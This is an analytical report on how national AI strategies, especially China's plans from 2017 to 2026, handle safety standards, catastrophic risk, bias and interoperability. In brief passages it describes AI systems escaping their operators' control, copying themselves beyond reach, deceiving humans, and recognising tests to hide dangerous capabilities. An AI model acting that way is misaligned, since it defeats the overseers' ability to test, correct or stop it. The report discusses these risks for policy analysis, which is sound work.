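# Safety and ethics standards in national AI strategies: catastrophic risk, interoperability and bias

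## What a government asks for when it calls for AI safety and ethics standards

A national AI strategy, or action plan, is a document that sets out a government's aims and tasks for artificial intelligence. Most cover skills, research funding, data and computing power, and most also call for safety and ethics standards, often in a single sentence. That call might cover a recruitment tool that marks down women, a medical device that fails, or a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Its scope in practice depends on documents that other bodies write later, and on whether any law makes them binding.

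A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how to build, describe, test or manage something. ISO and IEC, the two international bodies behind most of the AI standards discussed below, define it more narrowly as a document that experts have agreed on by consensus, that a recognised body has approved, and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) adopts this definition. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

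### From strategy to standard to law

A national AI strategy can give a ministry a task, set a date or pay for a laboratory, but it seldom binds companies by itself. Governments usually turn to standards bodies for technical detail.

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. It dates from 2017, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, according to ISO. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists Canadian, American, Irish, Japanese and Chinese conveners for the five main working groups, so American and Chinese experts already draft in the same committee, regardless of relations between their governments. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reported that more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended the committee's meeting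 in Singapore in April 2026.

Regional and national bodies work alongside it. In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which works with SC 42 on shared projects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance, including a widely used risk management framework. In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, does much of the work on AI safety under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A national body can also adopt an international standard unchanged. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) is an ISO/IEC standard with an Indian cover and foreword, and its adoption did not by itself oblige Indian companies to use it.

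Voluntary standards gain force in several ways. Legislators can write a standard into law or attach a legal benefit to following it. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, companies that follow harmonised standards (European standards cited in the EU's Official Journal) are presumed to comply with the law. Large customers can also require certification. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that pressure from customers will be as effective for AI as it has been elsewhere, because so many industries use the same models that no single group of buyers has much influence over the developers. A World Trade Organization agreement also encourages countries to base technical regulations on international standards, though with wide exceptions.

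California took a lighter approach that does not require developers to meet any particular standard. Its 2025 law on frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time), SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they incorporate national and international standards, according to the bill summary at CalMatters.

Under Chinese law, as summarised in China Justice Observer's *Standardization Law*, national standards are either compulsory or voluntary, and nobody may make, sell or import products that fail a compulsory one. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is a "technical document" rather than a compulsory standard, but companies assess themselves against it and submit the results when they file a public chatbot with the authorities, which they must do before they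 can lawfully launch it.

Where no such pressure exists, adoption is low. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who reported low adoption of international standards, except for ISO/IEC 42001. These interviews are about the best evidence available, because no public dataset records which companies use which standard.

### Kinds of AI standard

Some standards establish a common language for people or machines. ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms, so that "AI system" means the same thing in a contract in Seoul and an audit in Paris. Interoperability standards let systems, data or rules from different makers or countries work together. One that is relevant to AI is ISO/IEC 19941, which covers cloud computing. Roberts and Ziosi find little demand for purely technical interoperability standards, since companies' models rarely need to plug into each other ("AI is not like a rail gauge").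 Demand is greater for interoperable rules, which let a company satisfy several governments with one set of procedures. A call for interoperability in a national strategy may refer to either kind.

A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. One for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which ISO (2023) describes as a practical way to manage AI risks across an organisation rather than examining particular applications. Under Clause 6.1, the organisation first sets its own criteria for telling acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and compares the results with its criteria. Next it picks controls, checks them against a reference list in an annex, and records why it included or excluded each one. Finally, designated managers approve the plan and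 accept the remaining risk.

An auditor can verify that all of this happened. But clause 6.1 sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, so a cautious developer and a reckless one could both conform if each documented its own criteria and kept to them. The standard can still help with severe risks, because the impact assessment has to consider foreseeable misuse, and a company that worries about weapons can record that concern there and act on it. The company decides whether to do so. Clause 4.1 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, but neither that clause nor the planning clauses require the same for weapons or loss of control.

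Algorithmic bias is a systematic, unfair difference in how a system treats groups of people. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) covers its sources, statistical measures of it and methods for reducing it, while the ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality. TS 12791 grew out of a project on classification and regression, meaning systems that sort cases or predict numbers. Roberts and Ziosi question how far it applies to large language models, which produce free text for many purposes. Statistical measures also cannot determine what counts as fair, because discrimination law varies between countries and some harmful stereotyping is legal.

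Robustness standards concern whether a system keeps working under disturbance or attack. ISO/IEC 24029-2 sets out how to assess neural networks with formal methods, which can prove mathematically, for instance, that small changes to an input cannot change the answer. For generative AI, Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). SC 42 was still considering the proposal in April 2026. A common method makes test results comparable, but someone must still decide what result is good enough to pass.

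Tests for dangerous capabilities do have something like a pass mark, and the leading examples are in company policies. A developer names a capability, such as help with weapons, and sets a threshold at which a given duty or safeguard begins to apply. It tests its models against that threshold and commits to stronger safeguards, or to holding back, if a model reaches it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. The company policies had concrete thresholds and triggers for testing, but often gave no reason for where a threshold was set and no clear link between a test score and the likelihood or severity of harm. The ISO standards call for that reasoning in general terms, but were not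 written with frontier models in mind.

Because each company defines its own risk levels, a "high" rating at one need not match a "high" rating at another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* describes an effort to lay the groundwork for a common scale. It is doubtful that ISO should write that scale. Roberts and Ziosi argue that formal standards bodies suit well-established problems and should leave fast-moving technical questions to newer, quicker institutions that work in partnership with them. Their case study was fairness in language models, so applying their argument to weapons testing is an inference, but a reasonable one, because consensus among dozens of national bodies takes time in either field.

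### What counts as catastrophic

Catastrophic risk is a risk of harm that is very widespread and hard to reverse. For AI, the main sources are loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them.

Definitions of catastrophic risk differ enormously in scale. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. The two agree much more on how the harm would happen. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists expert-level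 help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human intervention, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Chin's six risks include close counterparts to all three, plus gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk.

Bias, privacy, ordinary product safety and catastrophic risk are different problems that need different evidence. An auditor can detect bias in a hiring tool by comparing outcomes across groups of applicants, and can order a correction afterward. An investigator can trace an industrial robot's fault to a sensor. But a tester has to check whether an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon before any harm occurs, because the aim is to prevent an attack. Success on one problem also doesn't imply success on another. A chatbot that serves speakers of every dialect equally well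 could still help them make a nerve agent.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, made the same separation. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability, because other bodies, including a United Nations panel, were looking at the broader concerns. Bias is no less important for that. People are already losing job opportunities because of it, whereas much of the catastrophic harm is still a forecast. But a bias standard does nothing about weapons, and the phrase "safety and ethics" makes it easy to assume that a government with such a standard has dealt with both.

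### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese uses a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them, and their choices vary. TC260 used "security" in the English title of its 2024 document on generative AI. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used "safety" instead, because they judged that the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, and less about deliberate abuse or sabotage. The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* uses "safety" in the title and "security" in the first principle.

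English usage is not settled either. In the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, safety includes protection from malicious misuse, and security means resistance to technical interference such as a cyberattack. A rule against using a model to design weapons would therefore fall under safety in their glossary but under security by the Georgetown translators' distinction. How often "safety" appears in a translated Chinese plan depends partly on the translator's word choices.

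*Anquan* also covers the political security of the state. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites a March 2025 standard that lists 31 safety risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity. The article disagrees with Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who saw a "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking in a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Ten of those companies contributed to the standard, and China Media Project infers that they gave safety the same politics-first meaning in the pledge. This inference goes further than the evidence, because a company can obey censorship rules and also worry about weapons. TC260's 2024 requirements contain both political content rules and a passage on biological and chemical weapons. The harm a clause describes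 is therefore a better guide to its meaning than the word *anquan*.

### Five questions to put to a clause

Five questions show how much a call for standards has settled. Which harm does it name? What does it have someone measure? At what level must something happen? Who checks? And what follows a failure? Take two invented clauses. The general one is typical of strategies:

> The state will develop standards for safe and ethical AI.

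The specific one might appear in a regulation:

> Before release, the developer of a frontier model shall submit it to the national testing institute. The institute shall give untrained volunteers a harmless laboratory exercise that stands in for making a biological weapon. If volunteers with the model complete more than 1.5 times as many steps as volunteers with internet search alone, the developer shall not release the model until a second test, with added safeguards, shows a ratio of 1.5 or below. The regulator shall fine any developer that releases the model before then.

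| Question | General clause | Specific clause |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | Open: "safe" could mean reliable, secure or politically acceptable | Help with biological weapons |
| What is the measure? | None | Steps completed with the model, relative to internet search alone |
| At what level? | None | A ratio above 1.5 |
| Who checks? | Nobody in particular | The national testing institute |
| What follows a failure? | Nothing | No release until a second test succeeds; a fine for breach |

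A ministry could carry out the general clause in good faith by adopting three sound standards, ISO/IEC 22989 for terms, 42001 for management and TS 12791 for bias, and still have no limit on what any model may do. A strategy is an early document, though, and a number fixed in a five-year plan could be obsolete within months. It is also normal to leave the detail to experts. These are good reasons to judge a strategy together with whatever its government writes afterwards, since the missing details matter only if nobody ever supplies them.

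Because the specific clause gives all five answers, an outsider can check and dispute it, but that doesn't make it a good clause. The figure of 1.5 has no rationale, the same weakness Ziosi and colleagues found in company thresholds. The clause also doesn't cover cyberattacks or loss of control. And a model that recognises the test might hide what it can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, which means testers could miss dangerous capabilities.

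Real documents often mix the two styles. TC260's 2024 requirements say that a provider must inspect each source of training data and may not use a source in which "illegal and unhealthy information" exceeds 5 per cent. This rule specifies the harm, the measure, the level and the consequence. The same document tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans or replicate itself, and to focus on the danger that someone may use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. These are the gravest harms in the document, but it sets no test, level or penalty for them.

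## China's domestic plans, from the 2017 development plan to the current five-year plan

Chinese ministries and expert committees have based much of their work on AI on the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, issued in 2017 by the State Council, China's central government. Most of the plan concerns research, industry, talent and defence, but it also sets dated goals for law, ethics and safety, and includes separate clauses on ethical norms, technical standards and safety supervision. The wording below follows the translation by DigiChina, a project at Stanford University.

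### The 2017 goals

| By | Law, ethics and safety | Size of the core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Initial technical standards; initial ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Initial system of laws, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI security | Over 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | More comprehensive laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies | Over 1 trillion yuan |

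Nobody could check whether China had met the goals in the middle column, as a statistician could for the industry goals. The goal closest to catastrophic risk is the ability to assess and control AI security by 2025, but the State Council did not describe what that ability would involve, so officials could have pointed to almost any testing laboratory as proof. The column's goals for 2030 omit this ability and concern only laws, norms and policies.

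The opening chapter of the 2017 development plan lists four concerns about AI: changes in employment, effects on law and society, violations of privacy, and trouble in international relations. The plan's research goals include human-machine systems whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Its clauses on ethics, standards and supervision contain no safeguard specific to such systems.

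### The five questions put to three clauses

| Question | Laws and ethical norms | Technical standards | Safety supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | Loss of privacy or property, poor information security, unspecified emergencies, "robot alienation" | Poor network security, loss of privacy | Harm to national security and secrecy, effects on jobs, data abuse, loss of privacy, unethical conduct |
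| What is the measure? | "Potential hazards and benefits", with no method | None; the standards were still to come | Complexity, risk, uncertainty, interpretability and economic impact, with test methods still to come |
| At what level? | None | None | None |
| Who checks? | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | An unnamed regulator, plus companies' self-discipline |
| What follows a failure? | "Accountability", undefined | Nothing | Tougher discipline for data abuse and for breaches of privacy or ethics, with no stated penalty |

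The clause on laws and ethical norms is mostly a research programme. The State Council called for work on civil and criminal liability, a code of conduct for AI products, and a system of traceability and accountability for establishing who was responsible when things went wrong. It gave priority to driverless cars and service robots because people were already using them. Liability suits those cases well because, when a car hits a pedestrian, investigators can trace the fault and a court can assign blame. It is less suited to a catastrophe, where no defendant could pay the damages.

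That clause also lists "robot alienation", without defining it, among the common international problems that China would study. The plan sets no other task on the subject. In Marxist theory, alienation includes the idea that people's own creations come to dominate them, so the phrase may be an early reference to loss of control. It could equally mean that robots would estrange people from their work or from each other.

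Interoperability is prominent in the clause on technical standards, both as one of four guiding principles (with security, availability and traceability) and as a type of standard to develop, alongside standards for basic matters, industry applications, network security and privacy. It seems to mean connecting systems here, rather than aligning the rules of different countries. The translators of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), from the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 (then known in English as NISSTC), rendered the same item as "interconnection". The committee quoted this clause to justify its own work and described stronger security standards as the only way to ensure that AI is secure, although the content of those standards was still undecided.

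The supervision clause comes closest to addressing larger dangers. The State Council called for research on how AI affects national security, an early-warning mechanism, a system of testing methods and indicators, and a test platform to support security certification. Regulators were to oversee algorithms from design to use. The clause was broad enough to support testing AI for its ability to design weapons, but it set no threshold for issuing a warning. The drafters' stated priorities were employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. They also paired national security with the protection of secrets, which suggests that they were at least as concerned about leaks as about attacks.

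The 2017 plan had no bioweapons test, but nobody then had a general-purpose chatbot to test. It is fairer to judge later plans, written once such systems existed, on whether they added one.

### Principles in 2019, ethical norms in 2021

In June 2019 a national expert committee on AI governance issued eight principles, which appeared in English as DigiChina's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They cover topics including fairness, privacy, shared benefits and the removal of bias from data and algorithms. Under safety and control, the committee said AI should become more robust and harder to tamper with. Under "agile governance", it called for continued research to anticipate "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", but didn't say which capabilities to look for. The quoted phrase links danger to rising capability, as do the capability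 thresholds that AI companies later adopted.

The same committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) contain the most direct statement on loss of control in this series of documents. Under the norms, people must keep full decision-making power and may withdraw from an interaction with AI or "terminate" a system's operation at any time. AI must always remain under human control. Another English version, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), has "suspend" instead of "terminate" and "meaningful human control" instead of "human control". An engineer would need to know whether the committee meant pausing a system or shutting it down, because these are different safeguards.

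Neither version requires anyone to check that the switch works. A right to stop a system does little good if the system can evade the command or has already copied itself to another computer. The committee did tell suppliers to monitor their systems, prepare emergency mechanisms and compensation plans, and be ready to help others intervene, which are useful preparations for a failure that somebody notices in time.

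The norms also require developers to consider bias when they collect data and build algorithms, and to strengthen ethics review at those stages. The ban on using AI to endanger national security or public safety, which would clearly cover a biological attack, is in the chapter for users, so it applies to the attacker. Developers have no matching duty to check beforehand whether their systems could help with an attack. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noted when it published its translation of the norms that the committee specified no means of enforcement and no punishment.

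### Targets for standards in 2020 and 2024

The plans for standards did set numerical targets, but these were counts of documents. The *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020), which the Standardization Administration of China issued with four other agencies, called for preliminary research on more than 20 key standards by 2021. They also called for an initial system of standards and a platform for testing and verification by 2023.

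Security and ethics formed one of eight parts of the planned system. The agencies wanted standards for the security of data, algorithms, models and supply chains, and for products in wide use or with urgent security needs, such as smart door locks, smart speakers, automated risk control and customer service. For ethics, they gave priority to healthcare, transport and emergency rescue. Product standards were a sensible place to start because some failures, such as a lock opening for a stranger's face, are obvious and easy to test for in a laboratory. But a general-purpose model can be dangerous in ways that no single product standard covers.

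By 2024 the drafters had caught up with the technology. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued with three other agencies, gave large models, AI agents and embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical machines) categories of their own. They set three targets for 2026:

- more than 50 new national and industry standards;
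- more than 1,000 companies implementing and promoting standards;
- a Chinese role in drafting at least 20 international standards.

Fifty standards on chips and speech recognition would meet the first target. Much of the list concerns technical compatibility, such as interface protocols for accelerator modules, exchange formats for biometric data, and the fit between chips and the software that runs on them. The part on safety and governance covers security testing, content labels, robustness, traceability, fairness, explainability and ethics review. The agencies planned standards on autonomous operation for agents, but they treated it as a technical function to specify and did not mention the danger that an agent might act against its operator. They did not mention weapons either.

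The guidelines from MIIT and its partners list topics for standards, and one of them, "safety and security testing and evaluation", is broad enough to include a test of whether an AI system will help with weapons. A standards committee could therefore write such a test without waiting for new guidelines. Under the current guidelines, it would be one of fifty standards and have no higher priority than a standard for digital humans.

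### AI Plus, August 2025

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus", is a directive to spread AI through the whole economy. It came out a month after China launched its Global AI Governance Action Plan, and the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats both as continuations of the 2017 plan. The AI Plus targets again concern growth, with new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030.

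Most of the safety content is in the last two of fourteen clauses. In clause 13, the State Council called for better laws, ethical codes, security assessment and filing. Filing is already compulsory for public chatbots, so a new safety test added to the filing process would have legal force, but the State Council proposed none.

Clause 14 lists three sources of risk: models whose workings are opaque, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. Hallucination is a more specific concern than anything in the 2017 clauses. None of the three is a catastrophic risk in itself, though opacity makes dangerous behaviour harder to detect. The drafters already had a fuller list of risks available in the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in September 2024.

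The same clause turns the early-warning mechanism of 2017 into systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and adds "categorized and graded management". Grading could lead to a threshold above which more dangerous systems face stricter duties, but the State Council did not say what the grades are or what would move a system from one to the next. Elsewhere it called for better assessment of what models can do, in order to improve them. Testers could also use some of the same measurements to find dangerous abilities.

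### The five-year plan for 2026–2030

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan at its session of 5 to 12 March 2026, Janes reported. Five-year plans cover the whole economy and society, and ministries take their priorities and budgets from them. The previous plan referred only briefly to innovation in AI safety technology. The new one has much more on AI safety, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis of all 30 mentions of AI in the text. The planners called for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, better laws and ethics guidelines, and risk management throughout an AI system's life. They also repeated the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in language close to Xi Jinping's remarks to the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025.

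The newsletter found only three concrete risks in the plan's AI safety passages: data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. It defends this generality as sensible in a document that has to last five years. That is a good reason to leave out a numerical threshold but a weaker reason to leave out specific harms, because "biological weapons" will mean the same thing in 2030. The planners were also evidently willing to name some risks.

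The planners were less reserved about capability. In the translation by EUCLERA, a technical assistance project on Chinese legal reform, the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* encourages "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" and calls for a comprehensive system for evaluating models. The newsletter translates the term as "AGI" and notes that the Chinese allows both translations, so the phrase need not refer to a machine that matches people at everything. The evaluation system appears in a section on improving algorithms, and the sentence introducing it does not mention danger.

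The word "controllable", which has appeared beside "safe" and "reliable" in Chinese plans since 2017, is also ambiguous. In some places it probably refers to keeping AI under human control. But in EUCLERA's translation, a passage on an "independent, controllable" ecosystem of computer hardware and software evidently concerns dependence on foreign suppliers. The word alone is therefore poor evidence that the drafters were thinking about loss of control.

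The plan lists few risks, but people at the same March meetings were aware of others. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" capabilities could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed an AI emergency system spanning several departments, with regular drills. The serving industry minister stressed that AI must remain under people's control. Ministries do not have to carry out what these speeches and proposals recommended.

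Officials had not yet written the rules that will determine how much of this becomes binding. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reported during the session that the draft plan called for refining AI regulations but gave no specifics. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, promised faster work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. The legislature's standing committee promised only more research on AI legislation, so the newsletter concluded that a comprehensive AI law was not imminent. It expected lawmakers to keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as they had recently done with the Cybersecurity Law.

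## China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025

The Global AI Governance Action Plan is a set of proposals to the rest of the world, whereas China's domestic plans assign work to Chinese ministries. It was released on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, gave the opening remarks. The official English version is *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In a line above the text, the ministry says that the conference published the plan, but does not name any ministry or committee as the author.

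Shanghai has held the World AI Conference since 2018. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) traces how it grew from an offshoot of domestic industrial policy into a channel for Chinese proposals on governing AI worldwide. The 2025 plan was addressed to "all parties", including companies and individual citizens, but its main audience was evidently other governments. On 30 July, China's representative to the United Nations sent the plan to the Secretary-General in a letter that the UN circulated to the General Assembly (United Nations, 2025, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, in Spanish).

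The plan appeared a few days after the White House released America's AI Action Plan. It builds on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping proposed in October 2023, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). The Initiative is a statement of principles. In the text submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, China (2025) warns of risks that are hard to foresee and asks all countries to give development and security equal weight.

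The action plan has thirteen points:

1. seizing the opportunities of AI
2. innovation
3. use of AI across industries
4. digital infrastructure
5. open-source development
6. supply of good data
7. energy and the environment
8. standards and norms
9. use of AI by the public sector
10. governance of AI safety
11. the UN's Global Digital Compact
12. help for developing countries in building AI capacity
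13. dialogue among companies, researchers and governments

Most of this is about spreading AI, especially to poorer countries.

### The point on standards and norms

In the first of Point 8's two sentences, the drafters support more dialogue between national standards bodies and back "the role of" three international ones: ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. The Chinese text, available in full as Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), is a little firmer, because its verb, *yituo* (依托), means to rely on these bodies. The proposal is moderate because it keeps the work in organisations such as ISO and IEC, where American and Chinese experts already draft together, and does not ask for a new body under Chinese leadership.

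The Action Plan also calls on industry to help speed up the writing of standards. This is normal, since companies usually supply much of the expertise on standards committees. The drawback for dangerous capabilities is that developers whose models might need limits would be helping to set them.

The fields for these standards are "security, industry and ethics". The Chinese word for "security" here is *anquan*, and *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, translates it as "safety". The security field could therefore include limits on AI help with weapons as well as protection against hacking.

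Algorithmic bias is the only specific harm in point 8. The Action Plan says countries should "actively eliminate" it, but does not say whom the bias hurts or how to measure it. Point 6 combines the elimination of "discrimination and bias" with more diverse training data and the diversity of human civilisation, so the concern may partly be about models that learn mostly from English text and know little about other cultures. An auditor would not find that problem by comparing a hiring tool's results for men and women.

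The plan then calls for a balance between "technological progress, risk prevention, and social ethics", but gives no rule for which should take priority when they conflict. Finally, it calls for a more inclusive and interoperable "standards system". Interoperability here seems to mean compatibility between different countries' standards, the kind Roberts and Ziosi found more demand for. Technical compatibility comes up in point 4, which calls for "interoperable AI and digital infrastructure" and a unified system of standards for computing power, and in point 5, which calls for better compatibility between open-source products along the supply chain.

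Energy and water efficiency, in point 7, would be the easiest of all these subjects to standardise, because a meter can measure both.

### The point on safety governance

Point 10 is more relevant to catastrophic risk. It begins by calling for "timely risk assessment" and targeted measures, which are supposed to lead to a widely recognized international safety framework. The Action Plan does not say whether this means TC260's 2024 framework or who should assess the risks.

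The Action Plan next proposes "categorized and tiered management", as does the later AI Plus directive, and a system for testing and evaluation. It calls on countries to "build" the testing system but only to "explore" the tiers. If countries built the tests and never settled the tiers, the test scores would have no consequences.

The plan calls for mechanisms to share threat information and to handle emergencies, though this passage is clearer in Chinese than in the official English version. Companies and governments already warn one another about cyberattacks. Similarly, an AI developer that catches a customer seeking help with a nerve agent could alert other developers before the customer tries their models. An emergency mechanism could cover a model that has copied itself onto computers its operator doesn't control. These are among the plan's most useful ideas for dealing with a catastrophe.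 To put them into practice, governments would have to agree on which events to report, to whom and how quickly. They would also have to keep some details secret, because a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help the next attacker.

The rest of point 10 covers data security, research on making models more transparent and interpretable, and "traceability management systems" to prevent "misuse and abuse". Tracing can identify a culprit and perhaps deter others, but it works much less well against someone who downloads an open model and runs it privately. The plan promotes open source throughout point 5, though it also calls for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities and limits the open flow of resources to "non-sensitive" technology. A model that can help design weapons might well count as sensitive, but the plan does not define the word.

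Point 10 of the English text also uses "standards" twice, once on data protection and once on secure development. The Chinese word in both places is *guifan* (规范), which can mean a technical specification but also a code or a norm. The translators used "norms" for the same word in the title of point 8, so these two passages may not be calls for technical standards.

| Question | Standards and norms (point 8) | Safety governance (point 10) |
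|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | Algorithmic bias; otherwise open | Misuse and abuse, poor data security; otherwise "risks and threats" |
| What is the measure? | None; the standards are still to come | None; a testing system is still to come |
| At what level? | None | None; tiers are to be explored |
| Who checks? | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
| What follows a failure? | Nothing | Emergency response, with no trigger or procedure |

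The plan's thirteen points do not mention CBRN weapons or loss of control in either language. The phrase "misuse and abuse" is broad enough to include an attack with a biological weapon. "Controllability" is one of the plan's stated aims, but the word is as ambiguous here as in the five-year plan.

Prominent people at the conference did talk about these dangers. According to Concordia AI, Yu Xiaohui warned that advanced AI could be misused for CBRN weapons. Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that evaluates AI safety and helps set standards. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, argued that AI that directs its own training could develop beyond human control. The drafters probably left these dangers out because of their audience rather than because they were unaware of them. Many of the governments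 they hoped to win over have no frontier developers and care more about access to AI than about limits on it.

### Detailed proposals or political control?

Concordia AI found "detailed safety proposals" in the plan and strong support for international measures such as joint testing. It considered the practical effect uncertain, because the plan was issued in the conference's name and no government body had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out. Concordia AI hosted a forum at the conference and co-wrote a risk framework for Chinese developers that was released there. These ties make its doubts about implementation more credible. The plan is detailed about mechanisms, which range from testing to emergency response, but much vaguer about harms.

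The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was a possible candidate for the work. This coalition of leading Chinese institutions appeared in February 2025 at the AI summit in France, and it presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety and security institutes. At the Shanghai conference, it ran the first main session devoted explicitly to safety. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission said at the session that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government", which was the first public confirmation of official backing.

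The session's most concrete product was a new version of the safety pledge that companies had made in December 2024. The companies promised to assess more thoroughly how people might abuse AI in "high-risk scenarios" and to prevent risks in "frontier fields". The new version did not define those risks, and it dropped an earlier reference to AI agents and embodied AI. Five more companies signed, bringing the total to 22. CAICT also published summaries of 43 practices companies were using to keep the pledge, but Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to show what any one company did.

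The plan's announcement prompted Alex Colville of the China Media Project to ask what the Chinese state means by safety, and he concluded that political control comes first. Colville's main evidence is the March 2025 standard, which lists 31 risks. It requires companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. In sample questions that one of the standard's drafting bodies helped write, Taiwan's democratisation counts as "undermining national unity".

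Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and gave stock statements about the government's efforts for all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but added praise for the government's work in the region.

This is good evidence of how China regulates chatbots at home but weaker evidence about the action plan, which has no clause on political content. Still, the plan's principle of "respecting national sovereignty" would leave each government free to treat political speech as a safety matter.

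The disagreement would matter in practice if countries began to accept each other's safety tests, as point 12 proposes. A ministry in Kenya that received a Chinese certificate stating that a model is safe would need to know whether the testers had asked the model about nerve agents, Taiwan, or both. The plan could have settled this by listing what a mutually recognised test must cover.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

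At the 2025 conference, Li Qiang also proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. On 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil (Caixin Global, 2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month (Yicai, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). By November, China's legislature had ratified the agreement and WAICO had 38 founding members, according to a Foreign Ministry briefing reported in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026).

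UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is nevertheless independent of the UN. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the agreement's aim as cooperation and governance that keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary mentions neither standards nor any particular danger.

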